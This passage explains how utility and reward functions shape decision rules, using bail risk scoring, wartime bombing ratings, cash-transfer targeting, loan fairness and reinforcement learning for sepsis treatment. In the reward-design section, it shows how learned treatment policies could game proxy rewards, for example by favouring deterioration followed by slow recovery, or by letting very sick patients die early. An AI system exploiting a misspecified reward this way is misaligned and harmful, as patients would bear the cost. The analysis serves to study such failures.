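As violent crime is weighted more heavily, more flexible rules revert to the original sooner, because they distinguish more combinations of risk factors, with fewer people in each. In the earlier draft, when Ben-Michael and colleagues let the points for each risk factor change as well, the learned rule reverted once a violent crime counted as much as about 5 flags. When a violent crime counted for less than that, the rule flagged fewer people and gave less weight to violent offenses and convictions.

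Even that result assumes that the effects of risk factors add up. If pairs of factors can interact, no change is safe at any reasonable level of confidence once the utility function weights a violent crime more heavily than one flag. A statistical test found no evidence of interactions among people without a flag ($p = 0.75$). This is somewhat reassuring, because predictions of what happens when others lose their flags start from this group. But the test can't cover every pair. For example, a current violent offense and three prior violent convictions together give at least 4 points, enough for a flag, so nobody without a flag has both.

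### What a flag costs

Adding a flag costs the county almost nothing once it has collected the data. Ben-Michael and colleagues still give it a cost because it may lead to detention, which is expensive for the county and can harm the arrestee and their community. Putting the cost on cash bail itself would be more direct, and they tried this in the supplemental appendix. They set the cost of bail at 1 and the cost of a flag at zero, then looked for better point values for the risk factors. No new rule was a safe improvement. The learned rule differed from the original only when they ignored sampling error entirely, and the difference reflected noise.

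The two analyses differ in whether the saving from dropping a flag is certain. If the cost is on the flag, dropping one always saves 1. If the cost is on bail, dropping a flag saves something only when it changes the judge's decision. The analyst has to estimate from noisy data how often that happens, and in the worst case the decision never changes and the saving is zero.

Much of the case for 95 percent fewer flags therefore comes from penalizing flags that may have had no consequences. For people with 4 points, the sheet barely affected the judge's decision, so losing the flag would probably make little difference to them. For people with 5 points, the sheet made cash bail much more common without clearly reducing violent crime, a pattern consistent with a harmful flag. But the trial was too small to guarantee that a rule designed to spare them the flag would do better.

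The utility function leaves out a good deal more:

- It ignores missed court dates and nonviolent crimes, and counts an assault and a murder as equally bad.
- It charges the same for a flag whether the arrestee pays bail that afternoon or loses a job while in jail. Surveys can ask people to weigh jail against crime, but a flag is neither.
- It is a standard utility, so it cannot single out needless harshness, as the loss function for release, supervision and detention did.

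The researchers tried one alternative utility function, in which the penalty for each flag rises with the share of people flagged. As expected, the learned rule flagged fewer people.

The analysis also assumes that one person's flag does not affect another person's outcome. If flags became 20 times rarer, the judge might take each one more seriously and be less reassured when there was none, in which case the effects measured in the trial would no longer apply. The study yielded few conclusions about the tool's other scores and its overall recommendation, because of how those rules are built and because few people had some combinations of risk factors.

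### Security ratings in the Vietnam War

*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) applies similar ideas to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which influenced where the US Air Force dropped bombs. The system rated regions of South Vietnam from 1 (least secure) to 5 (most secure). Every quarter, a joint civilian and military agency collected 169 indicators for each region. The system condensed them into 20 scores on subjects such as enemy military activity, public health and the economy, then combined those scores in three stages using fixed tables. Commanders gave regions rated 1 the highest priority for air strikes, but also considered other factors.

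Jia and colleagues build on work by Dell and Querubin, who compared regions just above and just below the cutoffs between ratings. Those just below were more likely to be bombed but otherwise similar. Dell and Querubin found that the bombing was largely counterproductive, because it increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement.

Jia and colleagues asked whether a better rating system would have avoided some of this damage. They used only the ratings for the last quarter of 1969, when commanders targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions, and surveys from January 1970. They kept the system's structure but changed its tables. As in Dane County, a region's scores completely determined its rating, so there is no record of how a similar region fared with a different rating.

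The re-analysis of the wartime security ratings starts from a prior, a set of assumptions about how effects are likely to vary, and updates it with the data. It then maximizes the expected outcome while capping the average probability, over all kinds of region, that the new rating leads to a worse result than the old one. Because the cap applies to this average rather than the single worst case, a conceivable but very unlikely disaster does not block a change. Where there are no data, however, the answer depends on the prior. In some simulations with noisy data, the cap even improved average results, probably because it kept the method from fitting chance patterns.

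The utility function counts only the outcome, with no penalty for any rating. Jia and colleagues considered three outcomes, regional safety, the economy and civic society, and the learned system weights the factors differently for each. For all three, they conclude that the original system rated regions as too insecure and overemphasized military factors. The learned systems rate most regions as more secure and rely more on economic and social factors. The original tables may have been pessimistic partly because they rounded down. For instance, they combined scores of 2 and 3 into a 2, and rounding down at several stages can turn a middling region into a target.

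Whether commanders should have wanted the new system depends on what they were trying to achieve. Regional safety is the outcome closest to the system's stated purpose, so an air campaign that increased insurgent activity was failing by the military's own standard. Economic and civic outcomes are further from an air force's usual aims, but they matter to residents and to a government that wants their loyalty. None of the three outcomes covers whether bombing one region protected troops in another or disrupted enemy supplies, and a January survey can't capture effects that took a year to appear. A commander could have accepted every estimate in the study and still objected that it left out the reason for the strikes. Answering that objection would require measuring those military benefits, which would have to be large to make up for reduced security on the ground.

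The learned rating also no longer describes how secure a region is. Under this utility, the best rating for a region held by enemy soldiers would be a 5 if bombing it would only make matters worse. If bombing did harm everywhere, the best system would give every region a 5, which amounts to advice to stop bombing. Commanders who realized this might have stopped trusting the ratings and chosen targets another way, and then the predicted improvements would not have followed.

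### Comparing a judge, the risk tool and a language model

Researchers can also compare an existing rule with the people it advises. Ben-Michael et al. (2024) use the Dane County trial to compare whether the judge alone, the judge with the tool, the tool alone and a large language model impose cash bail on the right people. A false negative is an arrestee who gets a signature bond and then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is an arrestee who has to post cash bail but would have done neither on a signature bond. The loss is 1 for a false negative, $\ell$ for a false positive and zero for a correct decision.

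Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail were false positives, or which ones would have behaved well on a signature bond. The trial can still measure how the tool changes the number of false positives. It randomly assigned which cases came with the tool's sheet, so the share of arrestees who would behave well on a signature bond is the same with and without it. If the judge gives signature bonds to 3 fewer such people per 100 arrestees after seeing the sheet, then 3 more of them must have gotten cash bail.

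Their counts of decisions imply the following rates.

| Decision-maker | Cases with cash bail |
|---|---|
| Judge without the tool | 25% |
| Judge with the tool | 26% |
| Tool alone | 36% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but the overall use of cash bail hardly changed, and the judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate. The tool alone produced substantially more false positives than the judge, and for violent crime it also made more errors in total.

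That last result owes a lot to counting both errors equally. The tool would impose cash bail on about 11 more people per 100 than the judge does. If $d$ of them would otherwise have been false negatives, the other $11 - d$ are additional false positives, and the tool has the lower total cost only if

$$d > \ell\,(11 - d)$$

If the two errors are equally bad, $d$ has to be above 5.5. But only about 5 arrestees in 100 committed a new violent crime, so the tool could hardly have beaten the judge even if it had caught every one of them. If a missed violent crime is 10 times as bad as needless bail, $\ell$ is 0.1 and the tool only has to catch a little over 1 more per 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a test that finds the values of $\ell$ for which the data favor the judge, favor the tool, or are inconclusive. This is more useful to a county than an accuracy score, because officials can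 look up the result for their own view of how bad each error is.

The language model also made worse decisions than the judge. It dates from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence of how current models would do. All the systems' results come from interim data on one judge's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

The comparison also depends on the definition of a correct decision, which is based only on how an arrestee would behave on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would pay the bail and commit the same crime anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that also considering how arrestees would behave under cash bail would require stronger assumptions.

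## Re-analysis of aid trials: helping the poorest or those who gain most

The bail and bombing studies weighed different kinds of outcomes against each other, but counted each outcome the same whoever experienced it. That choice is contentious for an aid agency. If the agency can help only half of the families that qualify, and the poorest would gain less than the others, it has to decide how much more a dollar matters to a poorer family.

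### Welfare weights

A welfare weight is how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. Suppose an agency can help only one of two households. The poorer one would gain 50 dollars a year and the richer one 80. If every dollar counts equally, the agency should help the richer household. If a dollar counts $\omega$ times as much in the poorer household, helping that household is worth $50\,\omega$, so the agency should help it when $\omega$ is above 80/50 = 1.6.

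With thousands of households, it is easier to derive the weights from a social welfare function, which converts each person's outcome into a number and adds the numbers up. A common family of such functions is

$$W(y) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha y}}{\alpha} \;\text{ for } \alpha > 0, \qquad W(y) = y \;\text{ for } \alpha = 0$$

where $y$ is a person's annual consumption. When $\alpha$ is zero, this is a plain sum. When $\alpha$ is positive, an extra dollar counts for less the more a person already has, and a dollar to someone living on $y_p$ is worth $e^{\alpha(y_r - y_p)}$ times a dollar to someone living on $y_r$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

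If the two households are single people living on 500 and 900 dollars a year, the choice flips when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.0011. The weight at that point is slightly below 1.6 because each additional dollar is also worth less as a person gains, which reduces the value of the gain of 80 more.

One argument for a particular $\alpha$ comes from attitudes to risk. People who did not know which household they would be born into would face a gamble, and the more they disliked risk, the more they would want to protect the poorest. Researchers can also infer the weights from whom an existing program helps.

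### Cash transfers in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied whether to help the poorest households or those that gain most, using a trial in 653 villages in western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded, gave 1,000 dollars to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. This was about 75 percent of an average household's annual spending. Interviewers surveyed households at randomized times between 9 and 31 months after the transfers were due to start, so the researchers could average the effects over almost two years.

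The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, in both villages that received the transfers and villages that did not. An algorithm used 16 characteristics, such as household size, livestock and meals eaten the day before, to predict each household's outcomes without the money and how much the money would change them. The predictions for a household never used its own outcomes. Haushofer and colleagues then picked the half of households with the lowest predicted outcomes per person (the most deprived) and the half with the largest predicted effects (the most responsive), and measured each group's actual outcomes. The amounts below are in dollars adjusted for local prices.

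| Outcome | Per person without the transfer: most deprived | Per person without the transfer: most responsive | Effect per household: most deprived | Effect per household: most responsive | Most deprived who are also most responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 | 26% |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 | 26% |
| Income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 | 45% |

If need and responsiveness were unrelated, the overlap would be 50 percent. For consumption and assets, it is only about half that.

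The evidence is strongest for consumption. A test clearly rejected equal effects of the transfer across households for consumption, but not for assets ($p = 0.53$) or income ($p = 0.38$). Even for consumption, the 95 percent interval for the gap between the two groups runs from 268 dollars in favor of the most responsive to 31 dollars in favor of the most deprived.

Household size was the best predictor of both need and effect. Larger households were better off per person and also gained more in total, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. The most deprived households had about three members on average and the most responsive about six. The gain per person was roughly 80 dollars in the most deprived households and a little under 70 in the most responsive. The most responsive households still gained more in total because a transfer of the same size reached about twice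 as many people. Comparing totals makes sense if everyone's dollars count equally and the agency pays each household the same amount. The trial did not test payments per person, which might involve a different trade-off.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. On an index of food security, based mainly on how often family members skipped meals or went hungry, the transfer helped the two groups about equally. An agency that cared only about hunger could target the most deprived without giving up any impact, even if it gave the poor no extra weight. For total spending on food, the most responsive households again gained nearly twice as much as the most deprived. Haushofer and colleagues prefer total spending because every household got the same sum and the index behaves like a per-person measure, but a charity set up to prevent hunger could reasonably prefer the index.

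### How much priority the poorest would need

In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive." To reach this conclusion, they found which half of households a planner would choose at each value of $\alpha$. The table gives their results for consumption and the weight that each $\alpha$ implies for the two people in the earlier example, whose consumption is close to the averages for the two Kenyan groups.

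| $\alpha$ | Value of a dollar at 500 relative to one at 900 | Most deprived households chosen | Most responsive households chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 400 | 96% | 29% |

In laboratory experiments in Nairobi, people's average $\alpha$ was estimated at about 0.001. At that value, the planner chooses some of the most deprived households and somewhat more of the most responsive. With a logarithmic welfare function, under which a 10 percent gain counts the same for everyone, the planner chooses a similar mixture, with 43 percent of the most deprived households and 78 percent of the most responsive.

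An $\alpha$ of 0.015 can seem moderate or extreme, depending on how it is described. Someone with that $\alpha$ would value a coin toss for 100 dollars at 33 dollars, which sounds like ordinary caution. But the same $\alpha$ makes a dollar to the poorer person worth 400 times a dollar to the richer one. A committee that chose $\alpha$ by thinking about small gambles could therefore give far more priority to poorer people than it intended.

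The 2022 draft concluded that, at every value of $\alpha$ in this range, the planner would choose at least as many of the most responsive households as of the most deprived. The published figures contradict that for the two highest values. They still support the claim that need alone is a poor guide for most plausible values, but this is mainly an argument for using both predictions. If the planner must choose between the two groups, the most responsive gain 405/247, or about 1.6 times, as much per transfer, so on these averages a weight above about 1.6 on the poorer group would favor it. That calculation ignores differences within each group, but it suggests that an agency that had to pick one simple rule could choose the poorest without holding extreme views.

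Haushofer and colleagues also warn that targeting the most responsive households could deepen inequalities. Widows headed or lived in 36 percent of the most deprived households, compared with 12 percent of the most responsive ones. If widows gain less because they have fewer opportunities, an agency that passes them over adds to their disadvantage. It might do better to give them longer or different support.

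### Five other trials

Most agencies have no trial to learn from. They can usually use records of people who received no help to predict who will do badly without it, but records of who benefited from help may be confounded. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested whether such records are still useful. They deliberately biased data from five randomized trials by removing a percentage of the treated people, starting with those with the largest estimated effects, and the same percentage of the untreated people, starting with those with the smallest. They then compared targeting by the biased effect estimates with targeting by need, defined as a poor predicted outcome without treatment.

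Sharma and Wilder also gave needier people more weight and looked for the point at which targeting by need outperformed targeting by gain. The weights depend on a person's rank by need, not on how many dollars poorer the person is. The table shows each result as a ratio of the weight on someone needier than 75 percent of people to the weight on someone needier than 25 percent. A ratio of 1 means that targeting by need did at least as well even with equal weights. They did not test weights above about 100.

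| Trial | People or households | Accurate predictions, 10% removed | Accurate predictions, 40% removed | Realistic predictions, 10% removed | Realistic predictions, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to very poor families, India | 796 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Job training, United States | 722 | 26 | 1.6 | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| Licorice gargle for sore throat after surgery | 236 | 55 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
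| Acupuncture for headaches | 401 | 43 | 18 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Small school classes, Tennessee | 3,712 | Over 100 | Over 100 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The realistic predictions use only characteristics an agency could know in advance. For the "accurate" predictions, Sharma and Wilder let the algorithm use each person's actual outcome, to imitate a much better model. With the accurate predictions, targeting by estimated effect beat targeting by need in every trial on the intact data, and usually still did after much of the data was removed. They conclude that the main obstacle to targeting by effect is the difficulty of predicting it, more than confounding or a preference for helping the needy.

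The accurate predictions probably exaggerate the advantage, because the analysis uses the same observed outcomes to help choose people and to measure how much they gained. Even if a treatment helped everyone equally, treated people who happened to do well would seem to have benefited most, and a policy that selected them would seem to succeed.

The realistic results are weaker and less stable. Only in the Tennessee trial, the largest, did targeting by estimated effect do significantly better than targeting by need with intact data and equal weights. In the job-training trial, no weight tested made targeting by need the better policy when up to 20 percent of the data were missing. Targeting by need did better with equal weights when 25 or 30 percent were missing, but at 35 percent it again did not do better at any weight tested. More bias should not make the estimates useful again, so chance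 must account for some of these changes.

Sharma and Wilder suggest that large administrative datasets may be more useful for targeting than people had thought. This depends on whether real confounding resembles the kind they introduced by removing data based on the size of the estimated effect. If the hypothetical hospital had not recorded severity, for example, its estimates could have been most wrong for the patients in greatest need, and their method does not test for that problem.

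### Need as a guide to gain

The two studies' results seem to conflict. In Kenya, the most deprived gained less than average, whereas in most of the five trials the neediest people appeared to gain more, although the estimates were imprecise. Differences between the treatments may explain part of this conflict. A severe headache leaves more room for improvement than a mild one, but a household may need workers and a market to earn more from cash.

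The trial of grants to poor Indian families is the closest match to the Kenyan one. With realistic predictions and equal weights, targeting by need did at least as well there as targeting by estimated effects. But the Indian trial had about a sixth as many households, and with accurate predictions, targeting by need did better only at a weight of 70. The contrasting results are therefore more likely due to too little data than to differences between Indian and Kenyan families, though the two programs also differed in what they gave and how long researchers followed the recipients.

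Both studies found that effects are much harder to predict than need. In Kenya, an ordinary regression predicted that the households it ranked as most responsive would gain about 820 dollars in consumption, but they gained about 350. The households it ranked as most deprived gained 335, so choosing households by predicted effect instead would have added almost nothing. The regression had fitted chance variation rather than real differences between households. Haushofer and colleagues preferred a method designed for estimating effects, which did identify a group that gained more.

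The researchers could discover the regression's error so easily only because GiveDirectly worked in randomly chosen villages, which let them compare each group's outcomes with those of similar households in villages without transfers. If village chiefs had picked the recipients, perhaps favoring people with promising businesses, hidden confounding could have distorted that comparison.

Even after a perfect trial, the agency would have to choose the outcome, the weights and the period over which to count gains. The agency and the recipients might also disagree about what counts as a gain. Haushofer and colleagues point out that their welfare function could represent either the households' own preferences or those of a paternalistic planner who wants them to save more. A planner who looked only at assets would record no benefit for a family that spent its transfer on a wedding, even if the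 family was delighted with the result.

### Separate utilities for deciders and subjects

A bank that refuses a loan loses some interest if the applicant would have repaid it, but the applicant may lose a home or a business. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three utility functions: one for the decision maker, here the bank; one for the people it decides about; and one for a social planner, such as a regulator, who cares about how applicants' utility differs between social groups.

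Left to itself, the bank would approve loans above a threshold probability of repayment calculated from its own four costs and benefits, as in the threshold formula for medical decisions. The planner instead looks at $U^s$, the average utility of applicants in each group $s$. Gupta and colleagues consider two ways of judging a policy:

$$\text{Rawlsian: } \min_s U^s \qquad\qquad \text{Egalitarian: } \sum_{s,s'} |U^s - U^{s'}|$$

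The Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the worst-off group's average to be as high as possible, while the egalitarian planner wants the gaps between groups to be as small as possible. Suppose one policy gives two groups averages of 4 and 7, and another gives both groups 2. The Rawlsian planner prefers the first policy because its worst-off group averages 4 rather than 2. The egalitarian planner prefers the second because it leaves no gap, even though both groups' averages are lower.

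Gupta and colleagues tried both standards on the German credit records. With a separate threshold for each group, the bank could keep about 98 percent of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian standard, but less than 75 percent if it closed the gap completely under the egalitarian standard. With one threshold for everyone, it could not nearly close the gap without a substantial loss. Approving some applicants by lottery gave better combinations of profit and equality than fixed thresholds did.

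Their method finds the policies that cannot be made better for the bank without becoming worse for the planner, or the reverse, and leaves the people involved to choose among them rather than recommending one. This is more open than building a fairness rule into the algorithm before anyone knows how much profit it would give up. But choosing from the list still means deciding how much of the bank's profit to give up for a fairer result, which amounts to setting another welfare weight.

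Averaging by group also hides differences between individuals that the Kenyan analysis includes. A policy can satisfy the Rawlsian planner while refusing the poorest applicants in every group, as long as other members of their groups do well enough. A planner who cared about individuals would need to weight each applicant, as Haushofer and colleagues weight people by their consumption.

All of this requires numbers for the applicants' utility as well as the bank's. The bank's accounts show what a default costs the bank, but not how much it harms the applicant. For an applicant, defaulting may be worse than being refused, so approving more people from a disadvantaged group could lower that group's average utility. Whether it does depends on how often they would default and how much worse defaulting would be for them than being refused.

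## Treatment over time: rewards in reinforcement learning from patient records

The policies discussed so far make one decision about each case. In intensive care, doctors adjust treatment every few hours, and each dose affects the condition they treat next. Reinforcement learning methods learn policies for such sequences of decisions. They score each step with a number called a reward, which serves as the utility function. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that designing the reward is the main bottleneck in applying these methods to patients.

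### Learning without experiments

At each step a patient is in some state, described by vital signs, blood tests and other measurements. Doctors take an action, such as giving a dose of a drug, and the patient moves to a new state. The value of a policy $\pi$ for a patient who starts in state $s$ is the expected sum of the rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = E_\pi\Bigl[\,\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr]$$

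The discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and four-hour steps, a reward on the eighteenth step, at the end of the third day, counts 84 percent as much as the same reward on the first step.

A program that is learning a game can try a move and see what happens. A hospital can't let a half-trained program try out doses on patients, so offline reinforcement learning uses only stored records. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state as the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

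$$Q(s,a) = E\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The program starts from guesses and repeats this calculation over the records until the estimates settle. However, an action may look best only by chance. Suppose three patients in some state got an unusual dose and all survived, while 900 of the 1,000 who got the usual dose survived. The unusual dose has the higher average, and any error in that average spreads to every earlier state that can lead to this one. Many offline methods guard against this by lowering the estimates for actions with few records, an approach called pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the principle as staying within the existing data.

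Pessimism doesn't help with hidden confounding, which can now arise at every step. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls this confounding the core problem in intensive care, because the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture.

### The AI Clinician

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids to keep up the patient's blood pressure. If that isn't enough, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. At that stage the patient is in septic shock, which kills over 40 percent of hospital patients who have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

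In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted patients into 750 states, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes. Five levels of each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if the patient died, and zero at every step before the end. The discount factor was 0.99.

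Without discounting, a value of 60 would mean an 80 percent chance of survival. With discounting, a patient with that chance has a value of about 51 with 18 steps to go and 57 with six. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) criticizes discounting for making values hard to interpret in this way.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a survival reward is simpler than its alternatives and harder to get wrong, but that learning from it takes more data. Each patient provides only one reward, at the end, for up to 18 decisions, and it doesn't show which of them mattered. Even a randomized trial of a single decision would need around 20,000 patients per group to reliably distinguish a 15 percent death rate from a 16 percent one. Sepsis datasets contain tens of thousands of patients in total, spread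 over 25 actions and many states.

Deaths within 90 days also depend on what happens after intensive care. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used deaths in hospital instead, to strengthen the link between doses and outcomes. However, a patient who leaves the hospital for a hospice then counts as a success.

### Rewards for intermediate signs

Blood tests change within hours, so a reward based on them gives the program something to learn from at every step. A widely used version combines two measures. SOFA is a score from 0 to 24 for how badly the patient's organs are failing, and lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Luo and colleagues give the reward for each step as

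$$r = -0.025\cdot 1\{\text{SOFA unchanged, above 0}\} \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

with 15 added at the end for survival and 15 subtracted for death. The function tanh limits the effect of large changes, since it never goes above 1 or below −1.

With these weights, a 1-unit fall in lactate adds 1.52 to the reward, while a 1-point fall in the SOFA score adds 0.125. Surprisingly, a 1-unit fall in lactate therefore offsets a 12-point worsening in organ failure, which is half the SOFA scale.

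Because the reward limits the effect of large changes, maximizing it can also favor doses that lead to sudden deterioration and slow recovery over doses that keep the patient stable. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 units in one step, then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four. The jump lowers the total reward by 2.0 and the falls raise it by 6.1 in total, a net gain of 4.1 even though lactate returns to its starting level. Raising the chance of survival by about 14 percentage points would add the same amount to the expected reward.

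An analyst can reward progress without changing which policy is best by giving every state a score $\Phi$, with zero for every final state, and adding $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole stay, the discounted sum of these added rewards depends only on the patient's starting state, so the choice of doses doesn't affect it. Many clinical rewards don't have this form. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* gives the example of a reward that penalizes increases in a patient's predicted risk of death, and warns that it might change the learned policy.

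A reward based on vital signs can go wrong even more badly. NEWS2 is an early-warning score from 0 to 20 that rises with abnormal blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and other vital signs. The version that Luo and colleagues tested subtracts NEWS2/20 at every step and 1 more if the patient dies. A patient who scores 10 throughout and survives for 18 steps accumulates a penalty of about 9 before discounting, while one who dies after two steps accumulates a penalty of 2. By this arithmetic, a policy that kills a very sick patient early scores higher than one that saves the patient slowly. The reward also improves whenever a vasopressor brings blood pressure back to normal, whether or not the patient's organs recover. Any proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, carries this risk.

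Researchers still used SOFA-based rewards in 2026. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers a SOFA-based reward to one based only on the final outcome, arguing that it suits step-by-step evaluation better. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) adds a penalty for vasopressor use and a limit on lactate. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) keeps the weights above and subtracts 10 points for breaking a treatment guideline. Since survival and death are 30 points apart, breaking the guideline would have to raise the chance of survival by 33 percentage points to be worthwhile. A doctor who trusts the guidelines might accept that threshold, but few would infer it from the 10-point penalty alone.

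### The same records under four rewards

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared rewards by training a policy on each with the same algorithm and settings, using 25,370 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. Three of the rewards were survival alone, a version of the SOFA and lactate reward, and NEWS2.

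They learned a fourth reward from discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital or dies. A language model read each summary and graded the patient's course from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 meant a rapid, possibly avoidable death, 2 a death after a long decline, 3 survival with severe complications, and 5 a good recovery. A second program then learned the reward from these grades, so that patients with higher grades received higher totals. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other.

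Unlike a survival reward, this reward can distinguish between survivors, but it still contains value judgments. The training formula gives the step from a slow death to survival with severe complications the same weight as the step from a partial recovery to a good one. The reward also ranks a rapid death below a slow one, which makes sense for grading care but may not reflect what patients want.

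To evaluate the policies, Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the recommended ones. They estimated how outcomes changed with that distance, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and how sick the patient was at the start. The table shows the difference in outcomes associated with doses one standard deviation further from each policy's recommendations.

| | Discharge summaries | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random doses |
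|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 1.65 | × 1.36 | × 0.99 |
| Days without organ support in first week | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock ends | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Fluid per four hours (mL) | +61 | +18 | +17 | +32 | +15 |
| Vasopressor dose (micrograms) | +4.9 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

The columns for survival only and for SOFA and lactate are almost identical. Adding intermediate signs seems to have made little difference, probably because the final outcome still made up most of the total reward. The columns for the other two rewards differ more. Patients whose treatment differed from the discharge-summary policy had received much more fluid, which suggests that this policy recommends less fluid than the others. Tan and colleagues conclude that it achieves good outcomes with less treatment, and that rewards based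 on survival lead to more aggressive treatment. But their charts of recommended doses cover only this policy and the doctors, so the size of the difference between policies is uncertain.

The evaluation is also biased toward policies with low doses. For a policy that never treats anyone, a patient's distance from the policy is the amount of treatment the patient received. Doctors give more treatment to patients who are getting worse, so patients farther from this useless policy would die more often. Adjusting for how sick patients were at the start doesn't remove the problem, because many deteriorate later.

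The random policy gives some evidence of this. Its advice is worthless, yet in Boston shock ended 4 hours sooner for patients whose treatment was further from it. A random choice among five dose levels differs by an average of 2 levels from no dose and 1.2 levels from the middle dose, so patients who needed little treatment are further from the policy. When Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the odds of death were 27 percent higher for each standard deviation of distance from the random policy, compared with 36 percent for the NEWS2 policy.

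The same doubt applies to the AI Clinician's results. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and that survival was highest among patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations.

The main alternative extends inverse-propensity scoring to many steps by multiplying the weights. If doctors had a 50 percent chance of choosing the recommended dose at each of 18 steps, only one patient in 262,144 would match the policy throughout. The estimate would depend on very few patients, or none. The score also depends on a reward, so each policy tends to score best under the reward it was trained on.

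Luo and colleagues ran 17,550 evaluations of ten policies on an older set of Boston sepsis records, using three rewards and nine performance measures. The ranking of the policies varied with both the reward and the measure, and for some combinations, random dosing scored higher than reinforcement learning. A good score for a sepsis policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward was good.

### Wrong rewards that did little harm

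Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward sometimes hardly matters. They trained about 16,000 policies, mostly for simulated robots, and replaced the true reward in many of the records with zero, a random number, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Researchers can run each policy on a simulated robot to see how well it does.

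The table gives results for two of their algorithms, ATAC and CQL, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. Hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling, walker2d has two legs, and halfcheetah is a running robot whose recordings never end early.

| Algorithm and records | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper, one mediocre policy | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
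| ATAC, hopper, many different policies | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| CQL, hopper, one mediocre policy | 85 | 55 | 37 | 89 |
| CQL, walker2d, one mediocre policy | 81 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| CQL, halfcheetah, one mediocre policy | 57 | 43 | 44 | 43 |

In the top row, a robot trained to do the opposite of its task did slightly better than one trained on the right reward, and about twice as well as the robots in the records, which scored 44.

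A hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterward. A pessimistic algorithm treats the unknown as very bad and avoids actions that lead there, even several steps later. If all recorded rewards are zero, the policy learns only to stay in familiar situations, which for a hopper means not falling. In these records, the robots that stayed up longest also went furthest, so the policy also does the real task well.

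Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to solving

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong. If every policy that does well on this problem is also nearly the best for the true reward, the wrong reward does little harm. They call data with this property positively biased. Records of a perfect doctor would be an extreme case, because the only way to stay within them is to copy the doctor. A good policy therefore needs either the right reward or positively biased data, provided that the records cover what the best policy would do.

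The rest of the table covers cases where the condition fails. Records from many policies contain many ways to stay close to the recorded data, and some of them are bad, so the learner needs the reward to choose between them. Halfcheetah recordings all have the same length, so the robot learns nothing from avoiding an early end. CQL was also much less resilient than ATAC, especially on walker2d.

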